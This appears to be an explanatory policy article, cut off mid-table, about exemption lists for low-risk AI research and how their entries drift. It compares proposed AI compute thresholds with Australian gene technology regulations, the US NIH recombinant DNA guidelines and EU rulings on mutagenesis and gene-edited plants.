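# Exemption lists for low-risk AI research and how they drift over time

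## What is an exemption list, and why would a regulator of AI research keep one?

An exemption list is a published list of activities that people may carry out without the licence or approval the law would otherwise require. Each entry describes an activity and usually attaches conditions to it. Regulators of radiation and gene technology have kept such lists for decades. For AI research, the idea is still mostly hypothetical. Several proposals would require official permission for some of that research, and the regulator would then have to decide which projects can go ahead without it.

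Exemption lists are needed because such a law has to be written broadly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a research institute's draft treaty to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. No state has adopted it. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour) by gradient-based or other learning methods. A student who fits a small image classifier for coursework is carrying out a training run under this definition. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and that it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. But they argue that banning machine learning alone might push researchers towards new methods that the wording doesn't cover.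 The breadth is therefore partly deliberate, and another part of the law has to exempt harmless work.

People who favour strict limits on AI tend to accept that some research should be exempt. *What's in a Pause?* (2023), a contribution to an online debate about a moratorium, took it as widely agreed that a ban would exempt academic research on current models. It would also exempt research to make future systems safer, as long as that research did not involve building dangerous systems. Entries on an exemption list carry conditions of this kind.

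### What an exemption does

Under *Application of the Concept of Exemption*, a 2023 radiation safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a regulator may exempt a practice in advance from some or all of the usual duties if the risk is too low to warrant control, or if control would bring no worthwhile reduction in risk. Users of an exemption must still stay within its conditions and tell the regulator if a change in their work takes it outside them.

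The guide also explains how the numbers on the list are derived. Regulators start with a dose they regard as trivial, of the order of 10 microsieverts a year for any individual. Modellers then use deliberately cautious exposure scenarios to calculate how much of each radioactive substance could be present while keeping people below that dose. The results go into a table, where a laboratory can look up its substance without asking anyone. The IAEA counts ease of use and consistent decisions among the benefits. The list also frees the regulator's staff to spend time on riskier practices.

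AI has no equivalent of the trivial radiation dose. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use the amount of computation instead. This is a weaker basis than it looks, because the same amount of computation can produce a more capable model each year as methods improve, whereas a given quantity of a radioactive substance does not become more harmful as physics advances. Much of the trouble with exemption lists for AI follows from that difference.

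Several other legal devices also spare people from regulation, and it is easy to confuse them with exemption.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, distinguishes thresholds above which training is prohibited from those above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only four of the proposals give figures, and their prohibitions begin between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. A threshold sorts projects by one number regardless of their purpose, whereas an exemption entry describes an activity and may use a number as one of its conditions. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, small training runs need no approval, but the separate restrictions on research have no minimum size. A tiny experiment on a much more efficient way to train general-purpose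 models could therefore count as restricted research.

An exclusion puts something outside the law. The IAEA excludes cosmic radiation at ground level and the natural potassium-40 in the human body, however large the dose, because no one can control them. Excluded activities carry no conditions, and a regulator usually cannot bring them under the law by editing a list, because the law itself defines its scope. That scope can be wider than people expect. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the European Union's AI Act.

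Regulators often have a notification tier between exemption and licensing. Work in this tier needs no licence, but someone must assess it locally, record it and report it. The regulator therefore learns that the work exists, which is the practical difference from exemption. Australia's gene technology rules, for example, list exempt work and notifiable work in separate schedules.

A safe harbour from liability protects people who meet its conditions from some legal consequences if their work causes harm. Unlike an exemption, it does not determine whether they need permission to begin. A researcher who is exempt from licensing could still face a lawsuit if no safe harbour applies. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes a safe harbour for models that developers release for anyone to download.

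An exemption list often needs a companion override list, which names activities that require a licence even when they match an exempt entry. For example, a regulator might exempt small models in general but use an override list to require a licence for small models trained to design pathogens. An override list looks similar to a list of banned work, but the activities on it are allowed with a licence.

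### Permitting by default and restricting by default

Lists of banned work and exemption lists also differ in how they handle activities that nobody thought to list. An unlisted activity is allowed under a list of bans until someone adds it, but under an exemption list it must wait to be added. Scher and colleagues use both approaches. Their restrictions on research name the areas that officials would control or prohibit, such as more efficient training methods and better AI chips, and leave the rest free. Under their "AI Technique Whitelist", a training run above 10^22 operations may use only listed techniques. They also cite an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all data on atomic weapons except what a commission chose to release.

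When a regulator fails to update a list of restrictions, new dangers get through, whereas an outdated list of permissions holds up new work that may be harmless. An exemption list is a list of permissions, so anything outside its entries is restricted by default. But an entry such as "training any model below 10^22 operations" permits everything that fits its wording, including techniques that did not exist when the regulator wrote it.

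### Is there a duty to be exempt from?

An exemption only makes sense where a law imposes a duty. As of December 2026, no AI regulator appears to publish an exemption list in the sense used here, mainly because almost none requires a licence for research.

China comes closest to keeping an exemption list for AI research. In April 2026 its industry ministry and nine other agencies announced trial measures, already in force, for the ethical review of AI research and development. According to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, work that may pose ethical risks needs approval before it starts from a committee, normally set up by the researchers' own institution. If the risks are no higher than those of daily life, the project leader still has to apply, but two reviewers can assess the work instead of a full meeting of at least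 five members. The measures also include a published list, which the government can adjust "dynamically", of work that needs a further review by outside experts, such as highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety risks. This is closer to an override list than to an exemption list. Harmless projects need no review because the measures cover only activities that may pose ethical risks, but the measures do not list which projects are harmless.

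The United States reportedly exempts some AI models from review without publishing a list of exemptions. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) both report that a new federal process for reviewing the most advanced models leaves out open-weight models made by US companies. Hess also reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The process covers models, not research projects, and is officially voluntary, so on paper there is no duty to be exempt from. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If that is right, developers depend on an exemption whose terms they cannot read.

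### What might go on the list

The most common candidates for exemption are training small models, studying the internals of models that are already public, and testing what models can do.

"Small" usually refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For the language models in common use a simple approximation holds:

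training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter requires per token: about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes the token, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. With 7 billion parameters and 240 billion tokens, the total is about 10^22, the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin to require approval. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to complete a run of that size. At the same rate, the smaller model would take about two hours. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

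An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall copies once they are released, so rules on the model's use have to work without the developer's help.

Interpretability is research into how a trained model works internally. A researcher might record which parts of a model become active when it processes text about a subject, then alter those parts and see how the output changes. This generally requires access to the weights, so researchers outside the large companies do much of it on open-weight models.

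An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One well-known evaluation consists of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. Others give a model a long task, such as finding a flaw in software. Evaluations and interpretability studies don't need to produce a more capable model, so at first both look easy to write into an exemption list.

### How an entry drifts

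Drift is a change in what an entry permits, or in how risky the permitted research is, while the entry's wording stays the same.

The models that an exemption permits can become more capable even if its limit stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^22 FLOP left unchanged for three years would permit models that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the regulator set it.

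The share of research that qualifies for an exemption can change over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If ordinary academic projects grow too, an entry with a fixed limit on computation that once covered nearly every university laboratory will cover fewer of them, and the rest will have to wait for licences. Over the same years, the models that the entry admits may become more capable. Raising the limit would exempt more laboratories but also admit still more capable models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

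An entry can name something that changes. "Interpretability on open-weight models" covers whatever models people can download at the time, so each new release extends it without any decision by the regulator. The "current models" that *What's in a Pause?* would have left to academics in 2023 would also change over time, unless the drafter fixed a date. How much this matters depends on how capable the public models become. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a plan to restrain AI development, points out that if catastrophically dangerous models existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips able to run them. An entry that let anyone run any open-weight model would then be hard to defend.

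A new technique can make an entry's wording ambiguous. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, there is no agreed standard for measuring "training compute". Most estimates count only the final run of the initial training stage, but the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). Suppose a laboratory spends 10^23 FLOP having a large model write textbooks and 10^21 FLOP training a small model on them. The small model is under a limit of 10^22 FLOP only if the compute spent writing the textbooks doesn't count, and the drafter may not have thought it necessary to specify whether it does.

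Regulators may also have to revise a list because they have learned more about the risks, even though neither the work nor the wording has changed. Experience can show that an activity which still needs a licence was never very dangerous and should be exempt. *What's in a Pause?* predicted that a moratorium's rules for a type of system would relax once safety experts reached a consensus that it was safe enough.

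## How does Australia write and revise its list of exempt gene technology work?

Australia has required licences for work with genetically modified organisms (GMOs) since 2001, and it has had a list of exempt work since then too. The government has amended the list several times as the science changed and has published its reasons, so readers can trace individual entries over two decades.

The Gene Technology Act 2000 requires a licence for any "dealing" with a GMO (a regulated activity such as making, breeding or transporting it) unless an exception applies. The exceptions that matter most to laboratories are in the *Gene Technology Regulations 2001*, which the Australian Government can amend without a new Act. A statutory official, the Gene Technology Regulator, administers the scheme.

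### The tiers

| Tier | Example | Before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques that are not gene technology (Schedule 1A) | Causing mutations with radiation or chemicals | Nothing, because the Act does not apply |
| Organisms that are not GMOs (Schedule 1) | Offspring of a GMO that inherited none of its modified traits | Nothing, because the Act does not apply |
| Exempt dealings (Schedule 2) | Growing modified laboratory bacteria in vessels of up to 25 litres | Researchers check that they meet the entry's conditions |
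| Notifiable low risk dealings (Schedule 3, Parts 1 and 2) | Keeping genetically modified mice or plants in a certified facility | A biosafety committee assesses the project |
| Licensed dealings (almost everything else) | Releasing a modified crop into the environment | The Regulator assesses the risks and issues a licence |

The first two tiers are exclusions. Unusually, this Act leaves part of its scope to the schedules, so the government can start or stop regulating a technique by editing a list. Schedule 1 lists organisms that don't count as GMOs and Schedule 1B lists organisms that do, with Schedule 1B prevailing when an organism matches both.

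Nobody has to assess or report an exempt dealing, but it must match an entry in Schedule 2, involve no modification beyond those the schedule describes, and involve no deliberate release into the environment. The entry for routine gene cloning depends on a table of approved hosts and vectors. A host is the organism that receives new DNA, and a vector is whatever carries the DNA in, often a plasmid (a small piece of DNA that copies itself inside a cell). The table lists baker's yeast with any vector, but it lists the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* only as strain KT2440, and only with plasmids that can't transfer themselves between cells. It also lists the cholera bacterium, but only one weakened strain.

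For a notifiable dealing, someone must send a written proposal to an Institutional Biosafety Committee, normally the research organisation's own. The committee records which entry the project matches, who has the training to do it and which facilities are suitable. The Regulator must have certified the facility to a given level of physical containment, or agreed to it in writing. Work can begin once the committee has made its assessment, but the Regulator doesn't have to receive a record until 30 September in the following financial year, up to 15 months later.

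Part 3 of Schedule 3 lists work that does not qualify as notifiable even if it matches a notifiable entry. Examples include creating a virus more harmful than its parent and any work with micro-organisms in the most dangerous risk group. This list does not apply to the exempt entries, which have safeguards written into their own conditions.

All remaining work needs a licence, unless one of a few other exceptions in the Act applies. The Regulator has 90 working days to decide on an application for contained work and up to 255 for a release into the environment.

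### Classifying one project

Suppose a laboratory wants bacteria to produce a rice enzyme. It inserts the rice gene into *Escherichia coli* K-12, a common laboratory strain, on a plasmid that can't transfer itself to other cells. The bacteria will grow in a 20-litre vessel.

The laboratory first checks whether this work counts as gene technology. Schedule 1A excludes introducing DNA into an organism if the organism's own genome sequence stays the same and the cell cannot transcribe the DNA, which means copying it into RNA, usually as a step towards making a protein. A plasmid can meet the first condition because it can sit in a cell without altering the chromosome. But here the cell must transcribe the gene to make the enzyme, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

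Schedule 1 doesn't exclude the bacterium either, so it is a GMO. The schedule excludes a bare plasmid that can't give rise to anything infectious, but not the bacterium that receives one. It also excludes some micro-organisms that have exchanged DNA within their species, or with other species in ways that occur in nature, but a bacterium given rice DNA fits neither description.

The project matches the cloning entry in Schedule 2. The table lists K-12 and this kind of plasmid in the same row, on the condition that the strain has no genes that would help the plasmid spread. Rice has no history of causing disease, the enzyme is not a toxin, the vessel holds less than 25 litres and nothing will leave the laboratory. The work is therefore exempt and can start that day.

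Now suppose the laboratory grows the same bacteria in a 30-litre culture. The project is no longer exempt. If the Regulator has certified the site as a large-scale facility, the work is notifiable and goes to the committee. Otherwise the laboratory needs a licence, because the override list includes cultures of more than 25 litres outside such facilities. Two 15-litre vessels would still be exempt, because the limit applies to each vessel. A limit on the computation in each AI training run would leave a similar gap for anyone able to divide the work into several runs.

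### Who can change an entry, and on what grounds

Sections 140 and 141 of the Act let the Regulator review which dealings are notifiable and which are exempt, and section 142 requires consultation. Section 74 sets the criteria for the notifiable tier. The Regulator must be satisfied that the dealing involves no deliberate release, and must consider whether it poses any risk to people or the environment, given how harmful the organism is as a pathogen or pest and how toxic its proteins are. If there is a risk, the Regulator must then consider whether the standard requirements for notifiable work would be enough to manage it. These criteria include no numerical threshold, so the Regulator has more room for judgement than a radiation regulator who starts from a trivial dose.

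These criteria have changed. The explanatory statement to the Australian Government's *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations 2011 (No. 1)* quotes an older version of section 74, which required the Regulator to consider whether the organism was unable to survive or reproduce without human help, whether the risk was minimal, and whether minimal conditions or none would be enough. The later version seems more permissive, because it allows a dealing to pose more than a minimal risk if containment is enough to manage it.

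The Gene Technology Technical Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, advises the Regulator on the science. The proposed amendments then go to a meeting of federal, state and territory ministers. According to the National Gene Technology Scheme's website, this meeting approves proposed regulations and the appointment and dismissal of the Regulator. The Governor-General makes the regulations, and Parliament can disallow them. States and territories may also need time to amend their own matching laws.

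### The 2019 revision

The explanatory statement to the Australian Government's *Gene Technology Amendment (2019 Measures No. 1) Regulations 2019* gives the dates for one full revision. The Regulator published a discussion paper on 17 October 2016 and received 740 submissions in two months. A second consultation, on specific proposals, ran from November 2017 to February 2018 and drew 450. The government registered the new regulations on 8 April 2019. Most changes took effect six months later, new rules on committees' records and reporting in July 2020, and the repeal of one entry in October 2020. The process therefore took almost three years from the discussion paper to the first changes, and almost four to the last. An AI regulator that took this long would be writing rules for methods several years out of date.

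Some of the changes relaxed the rules. One added two more bacteria, *Corynebacterium glutamicum* and *Zymomonas mobilis*, to the table of hosts because assessors had found the risk negligible. Another widened the entry for viral work to let laboratories copy a virus's complete genome inside an approved host without a licence, provided that no unmodified cell can express the genome and the experiment does not supply whatever the virus lacks.

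The revision also removed one kind of gene editing, known as SDN-1, from the law's scope. Tools such as CRISPR-Cas9 use an enzyme called a site-directed nuclease to cut DNA at a chosen place, and the cell then repairs the cut. Scientists can leave the cell to repair it unaided, which often produces a small mutation, or supply a template for the cell to copy. Since October 2019, an organism edited without a template has not counted as a GMO, as long as it has no other traits from gene technology. An organism edited with a template still counts as a GMO, even if the template changes only a single letter of its DNA.

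CropLife Australia's *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026), a submission from an industry body for agricultural biotechnology, quotes the two reasons the Regulator's office gave for excluding SDN-1. The first is that the resulting mutations are no different from natural ones, so they pose no different risk. The second is that inspectors would struggle to identify the organisms because they are indistinguishable from natural mutants. This second reason is about enforcement, so it would hold even if the organisms were somewhat riskier.

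A state can still restrict work that is excluded from national regulation. Tasmania has a moratorium on GMOs until 2029, and ISAAA's *Tasmania Revises Gene Technology Policy* (2026) reports that the state only allowed its farmers to use SDN-1 products in April 2026, more than six years after the national change.

By contrast, the revision tightened the rules for gene drives. In sexual reproduction, most DNA sequences have a 50% chance of passing to each offspring. A gene drive raises that chance, so a modification could spread through a wild population if a modified organism escaped. Before the revision, a laboratory could have treated a fruit fly with a gene drive as notifiable, because Schedule 3 had an entry for whole animals modified "by any means" at the embryo stage. That wording, which dates from 2011 or earlier, came to cover a new technique with a different kind of risk. This is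 drift in the sense used for AI entries. The government added gene drives to the override list, and work on them now needs a licence even inside a secure laboratory.

The gene-drive entry describes an effect rather than a technique. It covers any modification that makes offspring even slightly more likely to inherit a particular DNA sequence, so it should also cover gene drives built with tools that don't exist yet. An organism with only some of the components doesn't bias inheritance, so the entry doesn't cover it. Some researchers put the components in separate parts of the genome so that later generations tend to lose the drive, but they still need a licence once one organism has all the components.

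Other conditions had become too narrow. Several that applied to work with viruses and pathogens depended on what the inserted DNA might do. Deleting a gene or altering a few letters of DNA can also make an organism more dangerous, and the 2019 wording covers those changes too.

### The entry for mutant organisms

The government repealed one entry in Schedule 1, which since 2001 had excluded mutant organisms from regulation if the mutation did not involve introducing foreign genetic material. The drafters reasoned that such techniques mimic natural mutation. The Australian Government's *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations 2006 (No. 1)* left the wording unchanged.

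Gene editing then let scientists make chosen mutations without leaving DNA from another species behind. The results might or might not fit the entry, depending, for example, on whether a reader counted a repair template as foreign. By 2019 people were interpreting the entry in different ways, and the Australian Government concluded that changes in technology and terminology had made it ambiguous. An exemption for mutagenesis in European law raised a similar question.

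Repealing the entry made little difference to older methods, because Schedule 1A already listed mutagenesis by radiation and by chemicals. Officials knew of two organisms that depended on the entry, the bacteria known as NoGall and Vaxsafe PM, and the revision listed both by strain. They also asked the public whether anyone relied on the entry for other organisms. Nobody named one, but officials still delayed the repeal for 18 months in case they had missed something.

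The government in effect replaced one general description with several narrow entries. These are much easier to apply, but someone has to add to them whenever a new harmless technique or organism appears. The gene-drive entry shows that a general description can also be clear if it refers to an effect that scientists can measure.

### Time limits for people and projects

When the 2019 revision moved work to a stricter tier, people already doing it had one year to stop, obtain a committee's assessment or get a licence, depending on the new tier. Newcomers had to follow the new rules immediately. The 2006 and 2011 revisions also gave people a year.

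The Australian Government noted in 2006 that the affected projects were already in certified facilities, so the organisms would stay contained during the transition year. That makes the allowance easier to justify. The same allowance would be riskier for AI research, because people can copy a model's weights out of a laboratory far more easily than they can remove a contained organism.

Notifiable projects also have their own time limit. Since 2011, a committee's assessment has been valid for five years. A laboratory that wants to continue must submit a new proposal, which the committee assesses under the regulations then in force. The Australian Government gave two main reasons for the limit: periodic reassessment takes account of changes in the project and in the regulations, and the dates show which projects on the public record might still be running. The government phased the limit in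 for older projects, and by 2019 it applied uniformly.

The time limit applies to projects, not to entries in the schedules, so an outdated entry stays in force until someone amends it. Exempt projects have no time limit either, because nobody assesses them. A laboratory that has done exempt work for ten years has to notice for itself if an amendment moves that work to another tier.

### What the 2006 and 2011 revisions changed

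The 2006 revision, which drew on four years of experience with the scheme, replaced a list in Schedule 1 with a description. The list had named groups of bacteria known to exchange DNA in nature, and the Australian Government expected such a list to go out of date quickly as knowledge grew. The description covered any micro-organisms known to exchange DNA naturally, if they also belong to the lowest risk group. New scientific findings can therefore widen the exclusion without an amendment. This drift is intended, and the risk group condition limits it.

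The regulations take their risk groups from the 2010 edition of an Australian and New Zealand laboratory standard, as it stood on 1 September 2011. A later edition has no effect until the government amends the reference. For transport and storage, however, researchers must follow the current version of the Regulator's guidelines, which the regulations cite "as in force from time to time". The drafter of an exemption for research on open-weight models would also have to choose between citing a fixed version of a document and citing whichever version is current.

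The 2006 revision also widened an exemption for mice with a gene removed or switched off so that it covered almost all genetically modified laboratory mice and rats. The government cited the animals' long history of use, their inbreeding and how easy they are to contain. In the 2025 text, these animals are no longer exempt and are in the notifiable tier, at the lowest containment level.

In 2011 the Australian Government exempted some work with animals whose body cells had been modified by a disabled virus, provided the virus was no longer present and no germ-line cells, such as eggs or sperm, had changed. Work with animals that had received modified cells was already exempt, and the government considered the risks to be the same. Comparing new work with work that is already exempt makes a list easy to extend, but any mistake in the original entry carries over to the new one.

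### The 2025 amendments and the unfinished reform

The most recent amendments in force date from 26 February 2025. One of them broadened a 2019 entry, which had excluded the use of RNA to silence genes temporarily if the cell could not translate the RNA into protein. The entry now covers introducing RNA or DNA, as long as this doesn't alter the genome sequence or produce an infectious agent and the cell can't transcribe any DNA. The change took effect immediately and applied to organisms made earlier, so some of them were no longer classed as GMOs. Another amendment narrowed an exclusion for organisms that result from exchanging DNA within one species so that it covers only micro-organisms, and this took effect 12 months later.

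A much larger reform has been under way since a review of the whole scheme in 2017 and 2018. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Gene Technology Amendment Regulations* (2026), a consultation paper from January, sets out the proposed tiers. Exempt dealings would become "non-notifiable dealings". A shorter list of "designated dealings", including gene drives, would replace the override list and would override exempt entries as well as notifiable ones. A new permit would cover work, such as some clinical trials, that currently needs a licence but can be managed effectively with known standard conditions.

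The proposal would also change who controls the table of hosts. At present, adding a bacterium requires new regulations and the approval of the ministers' meeting. Under the proposal, regulations would still define the broad classes of exempt work, but the Regulator would list the approved hosts and modifications in separate rules. These rules would at first largely copy the existing table, and the Regulator could later adjust technical details as technology or the understanding of risk changed, within limits set by the Act and the regulations. In *Additional Information and Stakeholder Questions* (2026), the same department promises a separate consultation on the rules.

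CropLife Australia calls this flexibility "a two-edged sword". It wants the existing exemptions written into the regulations so that researchers and investors know the Regulator can't narrow them later by changing the rules. CropLife's members have a commercial interest in light regulation, but the concern is reasonable because a Regulator that can update the list quickly can also withdraw an exemption quickly.

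CropLife also objects to the treatment of gene-edited plants. A deletion made without a template would remain outside the law, while an identical deletion made by another editing method would need an entry on a public register of approved GMOs. The department replies that the register would be simpler than a licence, with fewer conditions, and would keep the public informed. CropLife would exempt any organism without "novel DNA", a term from Australian and New Zealand food law that covers, for example, inserted DNA from a species that has never crossed with the recipient's. This test applies to the finished organism, whose DNA a laboratory can sequence. AI researchers would find such a test harder to use, because they need to know whether training a model is exempt before the model exists.

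The industry body also complains about delay. In February 2026 it counted more than eight and a half years of review, nine public consultations and numerous missed deadlines. Official notices also show a long delay. *Outcome of the Gene Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2021), on the scheme's website, records that ministers endorsed the preferred framework in July 2021. Five years later, *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026), on the same website, reported that drafting of the bill was still unfinished and that Parliament had not yet received it.

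The latest consultation drew 50 submissions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026), updated in June, reports that a majority supported key elements of the plan, including the new tiers. Some respondents objected to the proposed 12-month wait between the bill passing and the new system starting. With that wait, the new tiers would take effect in 2027 at the earliest, ten years after the review began. Meanwhile, the existing list kept changing because the 2019 and 2025 amendments needed no new Act.

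## What happened to gene technology exemptions in the United States and the European Union?

Judges have played a much larger part in changing exemptions in Europe and the United States than in Australia, where the government has mostly decided when to change them. In 2018 a court narrowed a European exemption that dated from 2001, and in 2024 another court struck down a set of American ones. The oldest American exemptions had a less contentious history because the funding agency that issued them could revise them without new legislation.

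### The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued its first guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. The early rules were strict. For example, researchers were not to deliberately release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.

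The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, not a law, and other federal agencies later adopted them. Bills to extend them to private industry failed in Congress, though many companies voluntarily asked NIH to approve their work. An exemption from the guidelines therefore frees a laboratory from a funding condition, whereas an Australian exemption frees it from a legal duty to hold a licence.

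This made the guidelines easy to change. NIH overhauled them in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), which briefs members of Congress, an advisory committee discussed each proposal and any public comments in an open session, and the NIH director then made the final decision. The 1978 guidelines also required a broader committee. Fourteen people joined it in the last days of that year, and six of them were not biologists.

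Research with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that is also in Australia's table of approved hosts, was one of the main beneficiaries. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment it required for some experiments with K-12. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 80% of all studies used the strain, so a change to this one entry mattered a great deal, even though NIH did not relax the rules for all of those studies. NIH also exempted some K-12 experiments from the guidelines, a decision its director at the time wrote about in *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*. Meanwhile, the agency was supporting experiments to assess the risks of recombinant DNA.

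The exemptions are now in Section III-F of the guidelines. MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet* (2013) reproduces several of them. One covers organisms known to exchange DNA in nature. An appendix lists these organisms by group. Australia replaced a list of this kind with a description in 2006. Another exemption covers DNA that has acquired a transposable element (a stretch of DNA that can move around the genome), as long as the element contains no recombinant or synthetic DNA.

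A more general entry exempts experiments that pose no significant risk to health or the environment. In the 2013 wording, the NIH director, not researchers, decides which work meets this test, after taking the committee's advice and giving the public a chance to comment. Appendix C lists the results. An older version, NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions under Section III-F-6*, includes the purchase or transfer of genetically modified rodents and some work with cells in tissue culture. The test has almost the same wording in both versions. NIH can therefore update the list without changing the test, and Australia's unfinished reform would introduce roughly the same arrangement.

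NIH also proposed new rules for gene drive research in August 2023, and the changes announced in NIH (2024) took effect on 30 September 2024. They clarified the minimum containment for this research, explained what to consider when assessing its risks, and gave local biosafety committees and safety officers further duties. The process took less than 14 months and was much faster than Australia's 2019 revision. But NIH started later, so by the time its changes took effect, Australia had required a licence for the same kind of work for about five years.

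The whole framework may soon change. NIH launched a review in September 2025 to keep its oversight up to date with science and technology (NIH, 2025). CITI Program, which trains researchers, reports that NIH held six regional listening sessions before writing a draft. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the draft is dated 19 August 2026 and the final policy will replace the guidelines. The policy would cover research with biohazards beyond work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, and would sort projects into review categories by risk. A laboratory could then come under the policy for working with a dangerous organism that nobody has modified.

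NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) also invites comments on required templates for committee minutes and accident reports. Standard reports would make it easier to compare accidents across institutions, and so to judge whether a category of work deserves lighter review. NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still described the policy as a draft after comments closed in October.

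### Europe's exemption for mutagenesis

Under the European Union's Directive 2001/18, nobody may release a GMO into the environment or sell it without a risk assessment and official approval. An annex exempts organisms made by "mutagenesis" if the process uses no recombinant DNA and no GMOs apart from those made by exempt techniques. The annex doesn't define "mutagenesis". In 2001 the established methods used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and breeders then selected the useful plants.

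In 2015 a French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and eight environmental associations went to court over the exemption. They were particularly concerned about herbicide-tolerant rapeseed. They argued that newer forms of mutagenesis could produce the same kind of plant as inserting a foreign gene, yet were exempt from all the controls. The French government replied that any risks came from the way farmers grew the plants. It also argued that the new mutations resembled spontaneous or random ones, and that breeders could remove unintended mutations by crossing. France's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive meant.

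*Judgment of the Court C-528/16*, issued by the Court of Justice of the European Union in July 2018, first establishes that organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs. Their genetic material has changed in a way that doesn't occur naturally, and the directive lists mutagenesis as a technique of genetic modification. They therefore need approval unless the exemption applies.

The judges then had to decide how far the exemption went. They held that an exception to a protective rule must be interpreted strictly, but they couldn't tell from the word "mutagenesis" alone which techniques lawmakers had in mind. They relied on Recital 17, one of the numbered statements in the directive's introduction that explain the law. It refers to techniques that people have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record. The judges concluded that only such techniques were exempt,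 which excluded those that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001.

The court required an assessment without finding that gene editing was dangerous. It noted that nobody had established the risks with certainty, that they might resemble those of inserting foreign genes, and that breeders could now produce modified varieties far faster. This was enough under the precautionary principle, which allows action before there is proof of harm. Australia excluded some of the same edits from its law the following year because the mutations were no different from natural ones. Regulators who judge a technique by its record can disagree with those who judge the resulting organism, even when they all accept the same facts.

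In effect, the judges stopped the exemption from drifting to cover new techniques merely because the word "mutagenesis" described them. An AI regulator could not count on judges to do the same for an entry such as "interpretability research", because the European ruling depended on a statement of purpose that lawmakers had written 17 years earlier. A drafter who wants an entry to cover only established methods would do better to state that limit in the entry itself.

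The 2018 ruling left open how much a technique could change before it lost its exemption. Breeders had long exposed whole plants or parts of plants to radiation and chemicals. They could also treat cells in a dish and grow new plants from them, a method called in vitro mutagenesis. In 2020 the French court concluded that in vitro methods were too recent to be exempt. The French authorities didn't act on this, partly because the European Commission opposed separate rules for the two methods. The campaigners then went back to court.

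*Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the second ruling, sets out a more precise test. A modified version of an established technique loses the exemption if its new features are likely to produce genetic changes of a different kind or at a different rate. Growing cells in a dish does not by itself meet that test, so established methods remain exempt when breeders use them in vitro. The judges reasoned that the exemption would be useless if any change to a technique removed it.

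This test would be useful for AI because it depends on whether a new method changes the results. A laboratory could rewrite its training software without losing an exemption, but might lose it if the new software produced much more capable models with the same amount of computation. But somebody would have to measure the difference. The judges also didn't give this test until almost eight years after the first lawsuit.

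### Europe's numerical criteria for plants

The 2018 ruling left gene-edited plants under a law that, according to the European Commission's *New genomic techniques* page, predates the techniques used to make them. In 2019, EU governments asked the Commission to study the problem. This led to the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which lawmakers signed on 17 June 2026. It applies only to plants, on the grounds that scientists know less about edited animals and micro-organisms.

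The regulation covers two techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen places. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool, which consists of the plant's own species and any others that breeders can cross with it. A plant made with either technique falls into category 1, and escapes the GMO rules, if it meets these criteria:

| Feature of the plant | Limit for category 1 |
|---|---|
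| DNA letters replaced or inserted by targeted mutagenesis | Up to 20 in each change |
| DNA letters deleted | Any number |
| Mutagenesis changes within one protein-coding sequence | Up to three, not counting those in non-coding or regulatory parts |
| DNA from the breeders' gene pool | Any length, if it is continuous and either leaves the plant's own genes uninterrupted or creates a combination already in the pool |
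| All changes together | Up to 20 for each set of chromosomes |
| Intended traits | No tolerance to herbicides and no production of a known insecticide |

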